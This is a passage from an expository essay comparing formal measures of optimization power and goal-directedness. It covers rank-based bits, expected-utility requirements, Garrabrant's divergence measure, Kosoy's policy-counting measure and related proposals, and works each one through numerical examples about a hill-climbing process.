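The bits that Yudkowsky introduced in *Measuring Optimization Power* depend only on rank. In the eight-state landscape, state 3 has the second-highest value, 7, and scores 2 bits. It would also score 2 bits with a value of 8.99, just below state 7's, or 6.01, just above the third-best state's. But a climber stuck at 8.99 is only 0.01 short of the best value, while one stuck at 6.01 is 2.99 short. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the same objection, arguing that the second best of three outcomes should score more when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

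A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, so that the difference between two outcomes' numbers measures how much better one is than the other, as well as which ranks higher. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

### Two early attempts to bring in size

Stuart Armstrong concluded in 2012 that we can't score a gamble by averaging the bits of its outcomes. He took eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. A system that always achieves the second-best outcome scores 2 bits. A second system, with even chances of the best outcome (3 bits) and the fourth-best (1 bit), also averages 2 bits. If the utility of the best outcome rises to ten trillion, the second system does far better than the first. If the utility of the second-best outcome then rises to ten trillion minus one, the first system does far better. Both systems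 still average 2 bits in each case.

Two of his other objections concern the base distribution, and using a utility function doesn't answer them. The first is that the score can rise without the task getting harder. An agent that wants to print the smallest number it can will print 0, which scores about 33 bits if the printer allows ten digits and 66 if it allows twenty. The second is that the base distribution should describe a world without the system, while the outcomes the system achieves are worlds that contain it, so someone has to decide which of these worlds match.

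Altair also tried to use utility in 2012. He wanted a measure that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls, with a constant score meaning exponential growth. His tentative measure was the rate of change of expected utility divided by the size of expected utility.

This ratio changes if we add a constant to every utility, even though the preferences stay the same. In the halving process, let a state's utility be minus its distance from 0. Each step gains half the remaining distance, so the ratio is always 1/2. If we add 1 to every utility, the ratio becomes 1/2 at the second step, 1/6 at the third and about 0.001 at the tenth. Altair saw this problem and wondered whether utility has a natural zero, the point at which an agent has no resources at all, but it is hard to see what having no resources would mean for a hill-climbing program.

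Commenters suggested subtracting the average over all the agent's options from the result and dividing by the standard deviation, so that the score doesn't depend on the choice of zero or scale. If the options are the eight states, state 3 is 0.95 standard deviations above average and state 7 is 1.75 above. But if state 7 is worth 9,000, state 3 falls to 0.38 standard deviations below average. A climber that has reached state 3, improving its value from 2 to 7, then gets a negative score because a random pick would do better on average.

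### Six requirements that leave only expected utility

In 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether any measure of optimization could do for utility what Claude Shannon's information theory did for probability. Their measure would take three inputs: the base distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action achieves, and a utility function over finitely many outcomes. They set out six formal requirements:

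1. Small changes to the inputs never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. So does adding the same number to every utility.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the base distribution.
5. Higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
6. The score of a gamble between two results is the weighted average of their scores.

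The second and third requirements come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximizing expected utility. Those choices determine the utility function except for its zero and its unit, which can be set arbitrarily.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is the gain in expected utility over the base distribution, times a positive scaling factor. The standard-deviation score is one such measure. The sixth requirement means that the score of any distribution is an average of scores for single outcomes. The fifth means that these averages must rank all distributions exactly as expected utility does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then implies that the single-outcome scores are the utilities multiplied by a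 positive number, plus a constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant so that the base distribution scores zero.

(The requirements need an exception for utility functions that rate every outcome the same. Shrinking all the utilities towards zero never changes the score, by the second requirement, but by the first and fourth the score would have to approach zero.)

The scaling factor can depend on the base distribution and the utility function, so a clever choice of factor might still produce an interesting measure. But MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel treat the result as moderately strong evidence against finding a useful measure that meets all six.

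Expected utility suits some of our cases well. A rise in the one-example classifier's weight from 10 to 20 counts as between 1 and 217 bits, depending on the base distribution. If utility is minus the loss, the same rise adds less than a ten-thousandth as much utility as the rise from 0 to 10, whichever base distribution we choose. An asymptotic process then has a bounded score and its gains shrink toward zero, even if no best state exists. But the score may not exist. With the Cauchy base distribution, very bad weights are common enough to make the expected loss infinite.

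### What the other measures give up

Yudkowsky's bits meet the second, third and sixth requirements and fail the rest. If the value of state 8 rises from 6.99 to 7, it ties with state 3, whose score drops from 2 bits to 1.42. A random pick from the eight states averages 1.09 bits instead of zero. The fifth requirement fails, for example, when three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A process that always gets stuck on the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits, while one with even chances of the best and the worst averages 0.79, although its expected utility is 2 rather than 3.

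MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had earlier tried weighting the count by utility. They measured each outcome's utility above the worst, and calculated what share of the base distribution's total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This measure fails the same three requirements, and it doesn't fix the problem that prompted it. With three outcomes, the worst contributes nothing to the total, so the middle one scores 0 bits whether its utility is close to the best or close to the worst.

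They rejected the measure because a terrible outcome can change the score even if it is impossible, and they thought this could make the score arbitrarily low. The measure is fragile in this way, but on their formula, adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises the score of state 3 rather than lowering it, from 1.05 bits to 2, which is Yudkowsky's figure.

Altair's ratio fails only the third requirement. A method by John Wentworth, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also reviews, fails the second. It converts utilities into probabilities so that one unit of utility corresponds to one bit, so doubling every utility doubles the number of bits.

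### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the sixth requirement. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the base distribution that would give a result at least as good as the one achieved, so a process gets no credit for changing the world more than it needed to.

He measures disturbance by the *KL divergence*. We draw outcomes from the base distribution, take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's base probability to its new probability, and average the results. The average is zero if the distributions are the same, and it grows as the new distribution makes the usual outcomes rarer. To cover harm as well, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel subtract the least disturbance needed to get back to the original expected utility.

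A process that always halts on state 3 achieves an average value of 7. The least disturbing way to get that average from eight equally likely states is to raise the chance of state 7 to about 52 per cent, leave state 3 at 12.5 per cent and lower the others. The divergence is 0.61 bits. These are the scores for a process that always halts on state 3, under three different values for that state:

| Value of state 3 | 6.01 | 7 | 8.99 |
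|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Utility-weighted bits | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviations above average | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.47 |
| Garrabrant's bits | 0.25 | 0.61 | 6.3 |

Garrabrant's measure clearly resolves the original complaint because it separates a good local maximum from a poor one, whereas the utility-weighted score moves in the wrong direction. But a process that always reaches state 7 scores infinitely many bits, even though there are only eight states, because an average utility of 9 is possible only if every other state has a probability of zero.

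An example with two outcomes shows where the infinity comes from. Suppose each outcome has a base probability of one half, and an asymptotic process raises the chance of the better one to 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999. Yudkowsky's measure gives the better outcome 1 bit and the worse one 0, so the expected scores are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and they can never exceed 1. Garrabrant's scores are 0.74, 2.33 and 3.98, and they grow without limit, because each tenfold cut in the chance of failure eventually adds about 1.66 bits.

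If we extend Garrabrant's definition to continuous outcomes and let utility be minus the loss, a state in the ten-dimensional round bowl scores log₂(1/loss) − 0.29 bits once it beats the base average. Each halving of the distance to the minimum divides the loss by four, so it adds 2 bits, compared with 10 under Yudkowsky's measure. After 20 halvings, the totals are about 40 and 200 bits. The number of dimensions affects only the small constant in Garrabrant's score, but the score keeps rising after the improvements have become worthless.

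One commenter questioned whether a measure of optimization should follow expected utility. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the robbery counts as weaker optimization under the fourth and fifth requirements, even though it may be harder to do. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimization should count.

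Altair reserves utility functions for agents, and thinks agents need them because they choose between gambles. If states A to E run from worst to best, their order alone doesn't determine whether a 70 per cent chance of D and a 30 per cent chance of B is better than a 60 per cent chance of E and a 40 per cent chance of A. Gradient descent doesn't choose between gambles, because it just follows the slope.

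In the same discussion, a commenter suggested inferring weights from a system's behaviour. If a ball gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, perhaps the large hole has more utility for it. But the commenter admitted that it would be rather circular to measure the ball's success with a utility function based on where it usually gets stuck.

### Comparing policies instead of outcomes

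Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, compares whole *policies*, which are rules that fix what to do in every situation. *PreDCA*, an explanation of one of Kosoy's proposals, defines a system's score as minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the system's own. Kosoy has noted that, for a fixed goal, this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure with the policy as the outcome.

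We can work this out for the eight-state climber. A policy can go left, go right or stay in each of the six interior states, and it has two choices at each end, so there are 3⁶ × 2² = 2,916 policies. We score each policy by its average final value over all eight starting states. (If a policy goes back and forth between two states, we average their values.) The climber ends on 7 from four of the starting states and on 9 from the other four, so it scores 8.

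Only five policies do at least that well. One always reaches state 7. A second reaches it from every state except 8, where it stays, and a third from every state except 1, where it stays. The fourth ends on state 3 from states 1 to 3 and on state 7 from the rest, and the fifth is the climber itself. The climber scores log₂(2,916/5), or 9.2 bits, and the perfect policy scores 11.5. The climber gets stuck from half of its starting points but scores only 2.3 bits less than the perfect policy, because very few policies lead to good outcomes.

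This score depends on how much each state is worth. If state 7 is worth 9,000, the four starts from which the climber misses it matter much more, 25 policies do at least as well as the climber, and the score drops to 6.9 bits. That is still clearly positive, whereas the standard-deviation score and Garrabrant's both turn negative for a process that always halts on state 3.

The measure can also be used to compare different accounts of the climber's goal. Suppose the goal is to reach any local peak in as few steps as possible. Only one other policy does as well, the one that goes left from state 5 but is otherwise the same. The climber then scores 10.5 bits, 1.3 more than for the goal of reaching a high value. So by Kosoy's measure, the climber is better described as successfully seeking nearby peaks, unless that goal takes at least 1.3 bits more to state than the goal of reaching a high value.

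That penalty for complicated goals matters, but it isn't enough if all policies are equally likely. Commenters on *PreDCA* showed this with the made-up goal "do exactly what this system does". Each action added to this goal makes it one symbol longer, but divides the share of policies that match it by the number of available actions. With more than two actions available, the made-up goal eventually scores higher than every real one.

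The remedy is to make simple policies more likely in the random draw. A policy's score is then at most roughly the length of its shortest program, because the draw might produce that policy. If the climber can look up values, its program is only a few lines long however large the landscape is, so its score stays low even where it rarely gets stuck.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy extends the approach to systems whose goal and beliefs are unknown. Kosoy looks for the goal and beliefs that make the system's policy most impressive, after subtracting a penalty for their complexity. Kosoy expects a rock to have no single best interpretation of this kind, but hoped to prove that an ideal agent's utility function is almost unique. According to a later note, that conjecture is false as first stated, though other versions may hold.

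### Grading how well a goal predicts behaviour

More recent proposals measure *goal-directedness*, and some explicitly allow for failure. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. For each level of expected utility the system could achieve, they model the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then choose the model that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and score how much better it predicts than a uniform guess. The models cover every level of competence because the researchers didn't want to assume that only optimal agents have goals.

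Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, it scores 0.28 bits. At 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent it scores 0.53, 0.92 and 0.99 bits, and at 100 per cent it scores 1 bit. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 for 80 per cent and 0.69 for 100 per cent.) In this simple case, the formula is Garrabrant's with the two distributions swapped. The swapped formula averages over what the mouse does, so failures count for less as they become rarer, and the score has an upper limit.

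However, the ceiling rises with the number of decisions. Suppose a process can halve or double its distance from a target at each step, and its utility is minus the final distance. Always halving is the only optimal policy, so it scores one bit per step, no matter how small the steps become.

The stuck climber's score depends on the goal we test. In every state it can choose left, right or stay, and a push against either end leaves it where it is. If its utility is the value of the next state, it always makes the single best choice and scores the maximum, 1.58 bits per decision. If its utility is how close it gets to state 7, it averages only 0.38 bits, because it stays on state 3 and moves the wrong way from state 4. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always makes the *worst* choice scores as highly as one that always makes the best, and they suggest a change of sign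 for anyone who dislikes this.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) measures how goal-directed a policy is using two random policy generators, one more goal-directed than the other. It divides the policy's probability under the more goal-directed generator by its probability under the other. In one version, the more goal-directed generator picks some states to reward, then picks a near-optimal policy for those rewards.

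In a simple version, we reward two of the eight states equally and always go to the nearer one, tossing a coin if they are equally near. This produces the climber with probability 1/56, compared with 1/2,916 for a policy picked uniformly at random, so the ratio is about 52. If we reward only one state and accept only optimal policies, the ratio is 0, because no such policy halts in two different places. A process that gets stuck can look strongly goal-directed or not goal-directed at all, depending on which goals we allow.

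Similar problems arise in measuring AI models' ability. METR (2026), an organization that tests such models, discusses how to compare them when their scores rise with the money spent on a task. One common practice is to report the score at the plateau, but that isn't well defined if the score never levels off. The stuck climber has a clear plateau at 7, but the halving process keeps improving, so we can give it a plateau only by deciding how slow an improvement to ignore. Another practice is to report the spending needed to reach a fixed score. Like the benchmark runtimes described earlier, this is finite only if the model can reach that score.
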